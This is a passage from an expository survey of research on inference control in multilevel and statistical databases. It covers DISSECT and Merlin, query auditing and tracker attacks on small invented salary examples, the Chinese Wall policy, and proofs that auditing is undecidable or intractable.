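Garvey, Lunt and colleagues at the research institute SRI International designed a tool called DISSECT, partly to deal with missing links of this kind, and described the plan in the IFIP WG 11.3 proceedings. The designer gives the program the table definitions, including columns, labels and shared columns. The program draws the design as a diagram and prompts the designer for relevant facts that the tables don't contain, such as that cargo often reveals the mission. It adds these to the diagram, highlights any path from low data to a secret, and suggests which labels to raise. After making changes, the designer runs the program again to check for new problems.

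Asking the designer questions is the method's main advance over a closed-world search, but also its main weakness. A database with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs of columns, too many to ask about one by one. Garvey, Lunt and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to develop more focused questions. Even those could elicit only what the designer knew and thought to mention.

SRI completed a working prototype of DISSECT by 1994. According to Ashby and colleagues, it found two types of channel. Compositional channels are second paths through columns that the designer has declared as links between tables. Type-overlap channels use columns that hold the same kind of value but have not been declared as links. For example, a "supervisor" column in one table and an "employee" column in another may both contain staff numbers, so a user can match them. DISSECT could find type-overlap channels only if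 the designer had declared that the two columns held the same type of value.

The prototype could also repair a design. The designer marked the channels worth closing and gave each column a penalty for raising its label, and the prototype selected which labels to raise. It couldn't determine whether two paths had the same meaning, so the designer had to decide whether each reported channel was a real leak.

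The prototype used only a limited set of outside facts and assumptions, so it fell well short of the original plan, which included abductive reasoning and probability estimates. Ashby and colleagues classify compositional channels as a subset of deductive channels, which DISSECT's designers had expected to be rare and easy to find.

### AERIE and Merlin

Hinke and Harry Delugach at the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed AERIE, an approach in which the security officer first lists what an adversary must not learn. A program then looks for ways to infer each item. An item might be a thing, an activity, a link between things or activities, or a rule that an organisation follows. The program may use the database as well as stores of general knowledge and of knowledge about the particular field.

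In their main example, in the IFIP WG 11.3 proceedings, an equipment maker's database contains orders and delivery addresses, and the secret is that a construction project exists. The word "construction" appears nowhere in the database. The program works backwards as follows:

1. The store of specialist knowledge describes a construction project as involving digging, carrying or pushing.
2. Buckets are for digging, and loaders are for carrying or pushing.
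3. A backhoe, a type of digging machine, has both a bucket and a loader.
4. The database contains an order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California.

The program infers that there is probably a construction project in Bridgeport. This method is much closer to human reasoning than a second-path search is, and it can find a secret that the database doesn't store.

Deciding how much evidence is enough is the hard part. The features of a construction project also include a cost, employees and a location. Hinke and Delugach considered treating half of the features as sufficient, but a sports event or a newspaper publisher also has money, staff and a location. For every target, someone has to give the program the features that set it apart.

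They acknowledged that a search can fail because nobody can make the inference, because the program needed more time, or because finding it would take a better program. The security officer cannot tell which of these is the reason.

The working prototype, Merlin, was more modest. It searched for second paths using functional dependencies, which are rules that the value in one column fixes the value in another. If everyone of the same rank earns the same salary, then rank determines salary. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) showed that such rules cause leaks when the labels don't account for them. A user who may see everyone's rank but only some salaries can fill in the rest. If every warship carries the same weapons, someone cleared to see one ship's weapons knows what every ship carries.

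Merlin could find a second path between two columns and classify it by its labels. But Ashby and colleagues report that it was known to miss inferences, and that the project planned to move beyond functional dependencies. Merlin worked from the design of the tables, so it could not have used the Bridgeport order, which is a single entry in the data.

The Alabama team also wrote a program called Genie to generate large test databases with inferences built into them. Testing on such databases was the right way to find out how much a tool misses, but Ashby and colleagues give no detection rates for either DISSECT or Merlin. Their account shows that the tools could find certain types of channel, but not how many of the leaks in a real database they would have caught.

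### Leaks that only the data reveal

A designer needs to search the design for leaks only when the tables change, and the search doesn't slow down users' queries. But it can miss leaks that depend on the values people later enter.

UC Davis' project description, *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, describes an inference that a tool would miss if it searched only for rules covering the whole table. Job title doesn't determine salary in general, because two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but it may do so for junior jobs. A user who knows the junior pay scale can then work out those salaries from the job titles.

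The order of records can also reveal a secret. Hinke and Delugach describe a teacher who posts grades by student number to keep them private, but lists them in order of surname. Anyone with a class list can match the names to the grades. Garvey, Lunt and colleagues point out that timing has a similar effect. If a new flight and a new mission appear in two tables at the same moment, an observer can guess that they belong together, even though nothing in the design links them.

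These cases led the UC Davis researchers to examine users' queries and the answers. They aimed to make attacks harder, so that an attacker would need more queries and be more likely to attract attention, but they did not try to detect every inference.

### Repairing a design by raising labels

Once a tool has found a channel, designers usually close it by raising the label of something along it. In the company example, raising either the assignments or the visits to high would break the low path from project to client. But raising the assignments would stop low users from seeing who works on what, and raising the visits would stop the travel office from doing its job. DISSECT's designers wanted to raise as little as possible and preferred to raise items that appeared in several sensitive relationships, because raising one might close several channels.

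Binns noted that raising an item's label to close one channel may appear to open others. Low users see less than before, but the item is now secret, so any way of inferring it from low data counts as a leak. If the company raises the visits table, it must also check whether low users can infer from expense claims which clients an employee visited. If they can, it has to raise the expense claims too, and then look for anything that reveals those.

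Some links in a chain can't be relabelled. The law may require an organisation to publish certain data, and classifying what everybody knows is pointless. Hinke and Delugach concluded that if a secret follows entirely from common knowledge, no change to the database can protect it, except perhaps a cover story, which shows users with low clearance a false or vaguer value in place of the secret one.

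Cover stories can themselves cause leaks, because they need some true details to be believable. In another of Binns's examples, an organisation's speciality, Russian, is confidential, so low users see a record that gives the speciality only as "Language" but includes the real telephone number. A low telephone directory lists which employees have that number, and a low education table shows that one of them studied Russian. The real number makes the cover story useful, but it also lets low users link the organisation to that employee and infer its speciality.

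Rules about the data cause a similar difficulty. Jajodia gave the example of a value *A*, visible to users with low clearance, and a secret value *B* that must add up to less than 20. If these users know the rule and see that *A* is 15, they know that *B* is below 5. The designer can raise *A*'s classification, which hides it from people who may need it, or classify the rule. But the system can't enforce a classified rule on users with low clearance without revealing it, and if it doesn't enforce the rule, they may enter values that break it. Classifying the rule also doesn't help if it is already common knowledge.

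Finding the least damaging repair is also hard. Su studied leaks through functional dependencies that users already know. To prevent these leaks, whatever determines a secret must be labeled at least as high as the secret itself. Ashby and colleagues report that Su proved it is NP-complete to find labels that do this while keeping as much data as possible available. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

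A simplified version shows why the problem is hard. Suppose each secret follows from a pair of low items, so that raising either item protects the secret. If the pairs are *A* and *B*, *A* and *C*, and *A* and *D*, raising *A* alone protects all three secrets, but a designer who dealt with each pair separately might raise *B*, *C* and *D*. The best choice is obvious with three pairs, but when there are hundreds of overlapping pairs, finding the smallest set of items to raise is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover.

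Finding the best labels quickly is hard, but a tool could still find adequate ones. In the simplified version of the problem, it can take any unprotected pair, raise the labels on both items, and repeat until no unprotected pairs are left. This never raises more than twice the minimum number of items, though even that may be too many if people need those items every day. For channels that were impractical to close, Binns suggested leaving the tables as they were and having the database raise an alarm when someone entered data that completed the path.

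## Checking each query against the history of earlier ones

Query auditing tracks users, whereas Binns's alarm responds to new data, whoever is using the database. An auditor is a program that records a user's questions and the answers to them, and uses this history to decide whether the answers together reveal something protected. Most research on auditing concerns statistical databases, the target of Chen's attack with three averages. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that such attacks work because even an innocuous statistic contains small traces of the data behind it.

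Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, distinguishes offline from online auditing. An offline auditor goes through a finished list of questions and answers and checks whether anything forbidden came out, so it finds a breach only after the fact. An online auditor tries to prevent the breach, and works as follows:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The auditor works out what the user could deduce from the earlier answers together with the new one.
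3. If the user could deduce a protected value, the auditor refuses.
4. Otherwise the database answers, and the auditor adds the question and the answer to the history.

### Four salaries

*Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) gives the example of a database that holds four salaries, in thousands: Dalton earns 36, Jones 20, Rankin 18 and Smith 26. Users may ask for totals and averages but may not see individual salaries. A user learns that the four salaries add up to 100, that the two men, Jones and Rankin, earn 38 together, and that the two programmers, Jones and Smith, earn 46 together.

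Let *j* be Jones's salary. Then Rankin earns 38 − *j* and Smith earns 46 − *j*, which leaves Dalton with

100 − *j* − (38 − *j*) − (46 − *j*) = 16 + *j*.

No salary is negative, so *j* lies between 0 and 38, and Dalton earns between 16 and 54. Suppose the user also asks what Dalton and Jones earn together. The answer, 56, equals (16 + *j*) + *j*, so *j* is 20 and Dalton earns exactly 36. The user can then work out the other two salaries. An online auditor that protects exact salaries should answer the first three questions and refuse the fourth.

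To find such cases without doing new algebra each time, an auditor can write each question as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each person it covers and a 0 for everyone else.

| Question | Dalton | Jones | Rankin | Smith | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Men | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| Programmers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Dalton and Jones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

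If salaries can be any numbers, a set of totals reveals someone's salary exactly when its rows can be multiplied by constants and added to give a row with a 1 for that person and a 0 for everyone else. Subtracting the second and third rows from the first gives 1, −1, 0, 0. Dalton therefore earns 16 more than Jones, but neither salary is known yet. Adding the fourth row gives 2, 0, 0, 0, and halving that gives 1, 0, 0, 0. The same steps on the answers give Dalton's salary, (100 − 38 − 46 + 56)/2 = 36.

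A computer can run this test quickly with the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations. If a new row is a combination of earlier ones, the user could already calculate its answer, so the auditor needn't store it. The history for *n* people therefore never needs more than *n* rows.

The test checks only for exact values. It passes the first three questions although they narrow Dalton's salary to a range, and it would still pass them if that range were only 35 to 37. An auditor can check ranges too, but it has to find the highest and lowest possible value of each salary. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the existing methods for this as requiring a lot of time and memory.

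The test can also miss an exact value when users know that only certain values are possible. In an example from Shmatikov, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are each either 0 or 1, perhaps showing whether four people have a certain disease. The user learns that *x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1. No combination of these sums isolates one person's value. But the last two sums show that *x* and *y* are equal, and if both were 1, the first sum would be at least 2. So *x* and *y* are 0, and *w* and *z* are 1. Checking for this in general takes far more computation than the test for ordinary totals.

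A user's outside knowledge can defeat the auditor even in the salary example. Jones knows that he earns 20, so he can work out from the first three answers that Dalton earns 16 + 20 = 36, without asking the question that the auditor would refuse. The auditor can prevent this by starting Jones's history with a row for his own salary. Adam and Wortmann's 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, notes that a control protects better the more it accounts for each user's outside knowledge. The auditor can account for Jones's own salary because the database contains it, but it can't learn from the database that Jones once saw Rankin's payslip.

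### Why minimum group sizes fail

A simpler rule, which needs no history, is to refuse every question about a small group. Adam and Wortmann quote an account of the danger this rule addresses. In 1963, the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a list of 188 doctors in Illinois, divided into more than two dozen categories and then by specialty and area, so a reader could identify individual doctors.

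The rule also has to cover very large groups. Otherwise a user could find one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone, as in the attack on regional tax totals. A database with *n* people might therefore answer only if the group has at least *k* members and at most *n* − *k*.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing queries about very small or very large groups almost never protects individual records. In its example, the database of an invented college with twelve employees refuses queries about groups smaller than two or larger than ten. The attacker knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The database won't give the total salary of female computer science professors, because that group has only one member. But it will give the total for all five women, which is $90,000, and the total for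 the women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000, so the attacker can work out that Dodd earns $15,000.

The group of the other four women is a tracker, a permitted group that lets an attacker calculate the answer to a forbidden question. This one works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for everyone in the database. Any group will do if it has at least 2*k* members and at most *n* − 2*k*. In the college, the seven men are such a group. The attack on Dodd then goes like this:

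1. Ask for the men's total, 104, and the women's total, 90. Everyone together earns 194.
2. Ask for the total of everyone who is either Dodd or a man. The answer is 119.
3. Ask for the total of everyone who is either Dodd or a woman. Dodd is a woman, so the answer is again 90.
4. Add the answers from steps 2 and 3, which gives 209. This counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting 194 leaves her salary, 15.

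The attacker describes Dodd by her characteristics, so the questions don't have to include her name. To investigate someone else, the attacker keeps using the men as the tracker and changes only the description.

General trackers are easy to find. In a database of 1,000 people that refuses groups smaller than 10, any group of 20 to 980 people is one. Denning and colleagues proved that a database that refuses groups smaller than *k* must have a general tracker if it contains at least 4*k* people and distinguishes at least 2*k* + 1 classes of them. They cite the medical researcher Jan Schlörer's result that, if all values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing.

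Raising the minimum size doesn't help much. If the college answers only questions about groups of four to eight people, no general tracker exists. Denning and colleagues still calculated that Dodd had given 50 dollars to political causes by combining two groups, the mathematicians and the professors. They concluded that a size rule strict enough to seriously hinder an attacker would ruin the database for honest researchers, and might still not protect anyone's record.

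An auditor that keeps a history of earlier questions would catch the attack on Dodd. Subtracting the row for the other four women from the row for all five leaves a row with a 1 only for Dodd, so the auditor, using the test for totals, would refuse whichever question came second.

### Limits on overlap

The attack on Dodd worked because the two groups were nearly the same. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, asked how much safety a database gains by refusing groups that overlap too much with earlier ones. They assumed that every question asks for the total of exactly *k* people, that no two questions share more than *r* people, and that the user already knows *l* of the values. They proved that the user then needs at least

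1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r*

questions to learn a new value.

Suppose that each question covers ten people, that any two questions share at most one person, and that the user knows nothing in advance. To isolate one salary, the user has to cancel out all the others, and a salary that appears in only one question can't be canceled. The first question covers nine people besides the target, so each of those nine must appear again in a later question. Each later question can include at most one of them, so the user needs at least nine more questions, for a total of at least ten.

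If questions may share three people, the minimum falls to four. If they may share only one person but the user already knows four of the salaries, the minimum is six.

Dobkin and colleagues also looked for attacks that use close to the minimum number of questions. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, they found an attack that reveals a salary in 19 questions if the database holds at least 91 people. If it holds fewer than 55, no sequence of permitted questions reveals anyone's salary.

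These are firm guarantees, which a minimum group size alone doesn't provide. If the database stops each user after nine questions, a user who starts out knowing none of the salaries and works alone can't determine anyone's salary. But nine questions is not many for a researcher, and the overlap rule prevents ordinary comparisons. For example, someone who has asked about ten engineers can't ask about ten women if two of the women are among those engineers.

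The limits also depend on the type of question. Medians can reveal individual values, though they look safer than totals because a median doesn't identify the person whose value it is. Dobkin and colleagues showed that, with no limit on overlap, a user who may ask for medians of nine people can learn someone's exact value in at most 17 questions, as long as the database has at least eleven people with different values.

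### What a refusal reveals

For some types of question, even a refusal is unsafe, because the user can learn something about the data by working out why the auditor refused.

Answers about the highest value in a group can combine to reveal one person's value, because each answer sets an upper limit for everyone in the group. If the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries is 9, and the higher of Ann's and Carol's is 4, then Ann earns at most 4, so Ben must earn 9. In the test Shmatikov presents, the auditor finds the lowest upper limit for each person. If only one member of a group has a limit as high as the group's answer, the answer exposes that person's value.

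Suppose a user learns that the highest salary among five people is 10, then asks for the highest among the first four. If that is also 10, the auditor can say so, because any of the four might be the one who earns it. If it is lower, say 8, answering would reveal that the fifth person earns 10, so the auditor refuses. But a user who knows that the auditor refuses only in the second case can infer from the refusal that the fifth person earns 10.

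Shmatikov gives a worse example, due to Kobbi Nissim. The user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the highest. The auditor refuses. If the highest were above 5, the answer would be safe, because the user could not tell which of the three numbers it was. Answering is unsafe only if the highest is exactly 5, which means that all three numbers are 5. The user can therefore work out the whole database from the sum and the refusal.

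A refusal can also combine with a later answer to reveal protected values. Suppose an auditor guards three values between 0 and 100 and refuses any query whose answer would narrow a value down to a range one unit wide. The user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. The sum must therefore be at most 1 or at least 199, so both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values, and the auditor, which has no record of what its refusal revealed, answers 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two values are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

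One remedy is to record what refusals reveal as well as what answers reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that works out everything a user could learn from each refusal and takes it into account when judging the next question. Such an auditor would have withheld the answer of 50 in the last example. This method requires more computation, since the auditor has to solve a series of optimisation problems.

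The way a system refuses a query may also reveal information. Lipton and Wong warned that expert users could draw conclusions from error messages, response times, and the point at which a request fails.

### Simulatable auditing

In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) dealt with the leak by restricting the auditor to information the user already has. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a new question based only on that question and the earlier questions and answers. It doesn't look at the true answer to the new question or any other data the user hasn't seen. The user could therefore run the same program to predict the decision.

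For each new query, the auditor checks every answer consistent with the history. If any of them would reveal a protected value, it refuses, even if the true answer is harmless. In the example with five salaries, the history shows only that the highest of all five is 10. A query for the highest of the first four could return 10, which would be safe, or a lower number, which would reveal that the fifth person earns 10. The auditor therefore refuses the query whichever answer is true.

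A simulatable auditor prevents this leak because it makes the same decision for every database consistent with what the user has seen so far, so its refusal doesn't rule any of them out. A leaky auditor refuses for some of these databases and answers for others, so when it refuses, the user can rule out the ones for which it would have answered.

The simulatable auditor refuses many harmless questions. If each of the five people is equally likely to have the highest salary, the leaky auditor refuses the second question one time in five. The simulatable auditor refuses it every time, even though the answer would have exposed nobody in four out of five cases.

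A strict simulatable auditor is useless for data with only two possible values. Suppose each record says whether a person has a disease, as 1 or 0, and a user asks how many people in a group of 50 have it. An answer of 50 would reveal everyone's diagnosis. The true answer is almost certainly lower, but the auditor has to decide without checking it, so it must refuse. The same argument applies to any group, so the auditor refuses every count question. A usable auditor for such data has to allow some small risk of disclosure. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) develops auditors that use probabilities to limit partial disclosure from questions about highest and lowest values.

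Auditing totals of unrestricted numbers requires no such sacrifice. The test with rows of ones and zeros depends only on who was in each group, not on the answers, so an auditor that applies it is already simulatable.

The number of questions that auditor refuses depends on the size of the database. After the first three answers in the salary example, a user can calculate the totals for five of the fifteen possible groups. These are the three already asked about, plus Dalton with Smith (62) and Dalton with Rankin (54). The auditor can answer questions about these five, but the user learns nothing new from the answers. A total for any of the other ten groups would reveal all four salaries, so the auditor must refuse all ten for as long as it keeps the history.

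Nabar and colleagues found that an auditor for totals needs to refuse few questions when the database is large. With four salaries, it can give at most three independent answers, but with thousands it can give many more before they are likely to reveal someone's salary by accident. An attacker who deliberately asks for the total of all salaries, and then for the total of all but one, would still be refused the second answer.

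### LOCK Data Views and its history files

The mathematics of auditing deals with totals, medians and maximums. LOCK Data Views, a project from around 1990, applied auditing to a multilevel database, where users with low clearance read individual records. Ashby and colleagues describe it as an early attempt to monitor inference while people use the data. The database was to run on LOCK, a secure computer designed to meet the A1 standard.

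The system keeps a history of which files it has used to answer questions from users with low clearance. When these users have drawn on enough files to work out something secret, the system can raise the label of the next result or of the file they are asking about. It can also raise the level of the querying program, so that ordinary label rules keep the program from passing what it has read to people with low clearance.

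LOCK Data Views treats aggregation in much the same way. A designer can give a collection a higher label than its members, and the system checks this rule after assembling a result but before releasing it. The system also consults the history, so it can count what the user has already received. This addresses a weakness of ordinary limits on answer size, which a user can evade by asking for a few records at a time.

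Ashby and colleagues add that people may not try an attack if they know the system keeps a record. They also list several weaknesses of this approach. The first is that checking every question against everything a user has seen may be too cumbersome to be practical.

They also judged that the method covers only a narrow range of inferences, because it assumes that a violation will look abnormal in the records. In the payroll example, someone who already knows a colleague's start date can look up the salary table once and leave a record that looks like anyone else's.

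The check can also fail when the system deletes old records. Suppose it deletes them after 90 days, and a user asks for the first three salary totals in January and the fourth in May. By May the history is empty, so a single total for Dalton and Jones appears harmless. Keeping all records forever avoids this, but the files grow and each check takes longer. Ashby and colleagues similarly note that when people review logs for signs of aggregation, a determined adversary can easily avoid detection by collecting data slowly.

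The method doesn't address collusion. If one user asks for the first two salary totals and a friend asks for the other two, neither can work out anyone's salary, but by sharing answers they can work out all four. The auditor could prevent this by keeping a single history for all users, but honest users would then restrict one another, because once anyone had asked the first three questions, nobody could get a new total. An auditor that keeps separate histories has to trust users not to share answers.

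Query histories are also harder to maintain when the data change or are stored in several places. Adam and Wortmann point out that a snooper can compare successive versions of a database in ways that are difficult to foresee. If Smith joins the company in June and the total of all salaries rises from 74 to 100, anyone who asked for the total before and after can work out that Smith earns 26. In a history that records only the wording of queries, the second query would look like a harmless repeat. When several sites hold copies of the data, each site has to run its own checks, and it is difficult to combine the records of one user's activity.

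Amihai Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed a more precise way to track what each user has seen, which Ashby and colleagues also describe. The designer names a sensitive group of rows and limits how many of them each user may see. The system records which rows each user has received, so reading the same row twice counts once. It also looks for other descriptions of the same rows. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1 and the list of people in Building 1 is sensitive, questions about Division A count towards the limit too.

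This method improves on the telephone operator who gives out numbers one at a time without remembering who called. But it handles only single-table databases and simple queries that select rows by exact values. Its inventors expected they could extend it.

### The Chinese Wall

Auditing is easier when the auditor doesn't have to work out what the answers reveal. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gave a mathematical form to a rule, already followed by financial firms, that an analyst who has confidential information about one company must not advise its competitors. In the United Kingdom, the stock exchange's requirements for Chinese Walls had the force of law.

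The policy groups all files about one company into a dataset, and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may open a file if they have already opened another from the same dataset, or if they have never opened anything in that dataset's conflict class. A table with a row for each analyst and a column for each file records who has read what.

A new analyst can therefore start with any file. If she opens one on Oil Company A, she can still read about Bank A, which is in another class, but the system will refuse her anything on Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, it would refuse her files on Oil Company A instead. Neither company's files have a higher label than the other's. The system decides based on what she has already read, without examining the files' contents.

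Brewer and Nash argued that the standard model of labels and clearances can't express this. In their example, an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague, who has clearance for a competitor, to take over the analyst's work on one company. If the colleague has never used that clearance, the manager can exchange it for clearance for the new company, but if he has read the competitor's files, the exchange would break the rule. A clearance shows only what someone may read, so the manager needs a history of what the colleague has read.

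The check doesn't depend on the files' content, so it needs no list of inferences and no arithmetic. Its refusals also reveal nothing about the files, because the analyst could predict each one from the files she has already read and the published list of conflicts. The check resembles a simulatable auditor in this respect.

The rule is very coarse. An analyst who opens one trivial file on Oil Company A can no longer read anything confidential about its competitors. A firm therefore needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, and often more. In Brewer and Nash's example, five analysts each cover a different car maker but have all chosen Oil Company A, so nobody is left who may read about Oil Company B. To allow some comparison between competitors, the policy lets everyone read a separate set of sanitised data that disguises which company each item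 came from.

Even when reading is controlled, one analyst can pass information to another through a file. Suppose the first analyst covers Oil Company A and Bank A, and the second covers Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies a note about Oil Company A into the bank's files, the second can read it without opening anything forbidden. Brewer and Nash therefore allow someone to write to a company's dataset only if they cannot read unsanitised data about any other company.

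Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the model restricts writing very severely, since a user can get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. His alternative lets the conflicts change as information moves and adds walls in response. He proved that under his rules nobody can obtain sensitive information from competing companies.

The Chinese Wall policy, like any check that relies on a history, covers only what passes through the computer. Brewer and Nash assume that users know only what they have read on the system, but two analysts can still talk over lunch. The policy also blocks only combinations that somebody has listed as conflicts. It would stop an analyst from reading the files of two competing oil companies, but it would not stop the analyst from combining a salary table with a list of start dates unless a designer had put them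 in the same conflict class.

### Answering instead of refusing

In some cases any refusal reveals the secret, however the auditor reaches its decision. Suppose a user with low clearance tries to add flight 105 to the air force's table, and a secret flight already has that number. A database normally rejects a second row with the same number, but here the user would learn from the rejection that flight 105 exists.

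Dorothy Denning and others proposed that the database should accept the new row and keep both. Ashby and colleagues explain that the database does this by treating the label as part of the identifying number, a technique called polyinstantiation. Low users see their own flight 105, and high users can also see the secret one. The low row can then serve as a cover story, and the database refuses nobody. But it now contains two flights with the same number, and staff with a high clearance have to know which is real.

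Lipton and Wong proposed something similar for written documents. Their text processor removes the clauses a reader isn't cleared to see and repairs the grammar around the gap. In their example, a fully cleared reader learns that an operation involved 5,182 men of an airborne unit, a battleship and six reconnaissance aircraft. A reader with a much lower clearance sees a complete sentence that mentions only the battleship, with no sign that anything was removed.

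For statistics, the equivalent is to give slightly wrong answers. Ashby and colleagues report that the Census Bureau did this effectively in its public files by taking random samples, merging values into ranges, rounding numbers and inserting fake records. They warn against using such methods on a working database, whose users need individual entries to be correct, as a payroll office does with salaries.

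Denning and colleagues had already pointed out in 1979 that a database can't keep individual records completely secret and also give exact statistics about any group a user chooses. Its owner can give inexact statistics instead, but an attacker who collects enough of them may still be able to reconstruct much of the data.

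## What was proved undecidable, intractable or impossible

Better programs could have fixed some of the failures covered so far. Merlin, for instance, missed inferences because it searched with only one type of rule. But researchers also proved that no program can carry out certain checks in every case, that other checks probably take too long on large databases, and that no useful database can provide certain guarantees. Each proof depends on assumptions about the data, the questions or what users know, so the limit may not apply to a system for which one of these assumptions is false.

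### Searches that may never end

*Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) examined how users might combine authorised information to infer unauthorised information. As Ashby and colleagues describe its definition, a database has an inference problem if all the answers that users with a given clearance could ever receive together imply something that isn't already among them. The definition leaves the method of inference open, so users might reason in first-order logic (the standard formal language for statements such as "every flight has a mission") or use statistics or expert knowledge.

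Goguen and Meseguer noted that, for most inference systems of interest, it is at best semidecidable whether a fact follows from a set of other facts. A question is semidecidable if some procedure always confirms a "yes" answer eventually but may run forever when the answer is "no". In first-order logic, for example, a program can go through all possible proofs from the permitted facts, shortest first, until it finds one that ends with the secret. It will eventually find a proof if the secret follows from those facts, but otherwise it may never stop, and there is no general way to tell during the search whether a proof is still to come.

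No program can always determine correctly whether a secret follows from low data, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Low facts and rules can describe any program's starting state and each step it takes. If we add a rule that a certain secret is true if the program stops, the secret follows from the low data exactly when the program stops. A perfect leak detector could therefore determine whether any program stops.

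Here a "yes" means that the secret leaks. A search can therefore prove that a database is unsafe, but it may never prove that a database is safe, which is what a security officer wants to know. The officer can get a weaker assurance by limiting the length of the proofs searched. There are only finitely many proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, so a program can in principle check them all and report whether any reaches the secret.

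Bhavani Thuraisingham presented a theorem about the inference problem as a whole in *Recursion Theoretic Properties of the Inference Problem in Database Security*, a paper she gave at a workshop in New Hampshire in June 1990. According to Sandhu (1991), in *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III*, she showed that it is undecidable whether a database is insecure, which means that no program can answer the question correctly for every database.

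Sandhu was not surprised by this and said it could be shown in many other ways. The argument from the halting problem is one. In Sandhu's account, the new part was a link to degrees of unsolvability, which rank undecidable problems by difficulty. One problem ranks no higher than another if a program that could look up the answers to the second could solve the first.

### Rules that a program can check

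Undecidability results of this kind depend on rules rich enough to describe any computation. Many database rules are much simpler. Suppose a database records which of 100 people are fathers of others in the group, and the only rule is that a father's father is a grandfather. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible statements of the form "X is Y's grandfather". A program that applies the rule until it produces nothing new must eventually stop, because it can add at most 10,000 statements. If the secret isn't among the stored facts or the added statements, it doesn't follow from those facts and this rule.

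The same method can run forever if a rule introduces new people. For example, if every employee must have a supervisor who is also an employee, a program may add an unnamed supervisor for Ann, then another for that supervisor, and so on.

A program can quickly work out everything that follows from a list of functional dependencies, the rules that Merlin used. Template dependencies are rules which require that if a table contains rows in a certain pattern, it also contains another row of a certain form. For these, Gurevich and Lewis proved in *The Inference Problem for Template Dependencies* that it is undecidable whether one rule follows from others. That question is the "inference problem" in their title, but a leak detector that reasons with template dependencies would have to answer it too.

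Thuraisingham wrote in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* that after the proof, researchers developed methods for particular types of inference. Ashby and colleagues describe one from MITRE, where she worked. The prototype added a program called a constraint processor to a commercial database. A designer might write a constraint that a ship's location and its mission are classified together, though each is unclassified alone. Before running a query, the processor checks the constraints, the rows the user has already received and a store of outside knowledge. It then changes the query or removes part of the answer to prevent a violation. The processor doesn't have to solve the general problem because it enforces only the constraints that someone has written.

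A program would miss leaks that depend on outside knowledge even if every question in logic were decidable. Ashby and colleagues give this as a separate reason why there is no general solution.

### Yes-or-no data and the limits of fast auditing

If a database records only whether each of *n* people has a disease, an auditor can always find out what the answers to queries reveal. The auditor can go through all 2ⁿ possible databases, keep those that fit the answers, and check whether anyone has the same value in every one that remains. But with 40 people there are already more than a trillion databases to check.

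In *Auditing Boolean attributes* (2003), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that auditing totals of such data is coNP-complete. A fast method for any coNP-complete problem would give a fast method for every NP-complete problem, such as Su's labelling problem, and vice versa. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, whereas in a coNP-complete problem the "no" answer has one. In auditing, "no" means that the totals reveal nobody's value. The proof gives two possible databases for each person, both of which fit all the totals, but the person has the disease in only one of them.

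*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a brief proof that auditing totals is this hard. The proof relies on an NP-complete puzzle in which the player gets a list of three-person groups and must choose people so that each group contains exactly one chosen person. For the groups ABC, ADE and BDF, choosing A and F works.

Suppose each group becomes a question to the database, and the answer is always that one of the three people has the disease. The database also includes another person, Zoe, whom none of the questions covers. If the puzzle has a solution, Zoe's value could be either 0 or 1, so the answers don't reveal it. If the puzzle has no solution, no database fits the answers, and Zoe's value counts as revealed under Jonsson and Krokhin's definition. An auditor that could always decide quickly whether Zoe's value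 is revealed could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

A small change to the proof shows that auditors can face the hard cases even when the database is truthful and its answers never contradict one another. The change adds Zoe to every group and keeps each answer at 1. These answers are consistent, because Zoe could be the only person with the disease. She could be healthy only if exactly one person in each original group has it, which requires a solution to the puzzle. The answers therefore reveal that Zoe has the disease exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

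Kleinberg and colleagues also found that an auditor can work quickly when every question covers a range on one scale, such as all patients aged 30 to 45. Suppose four patients are listed in order of age. One of the first three has the disease, and two of the last three have it. Both groups include the second and third patients, so the difference must come from the first and fourth. The fourth patient therefore has the disease and the first does not.

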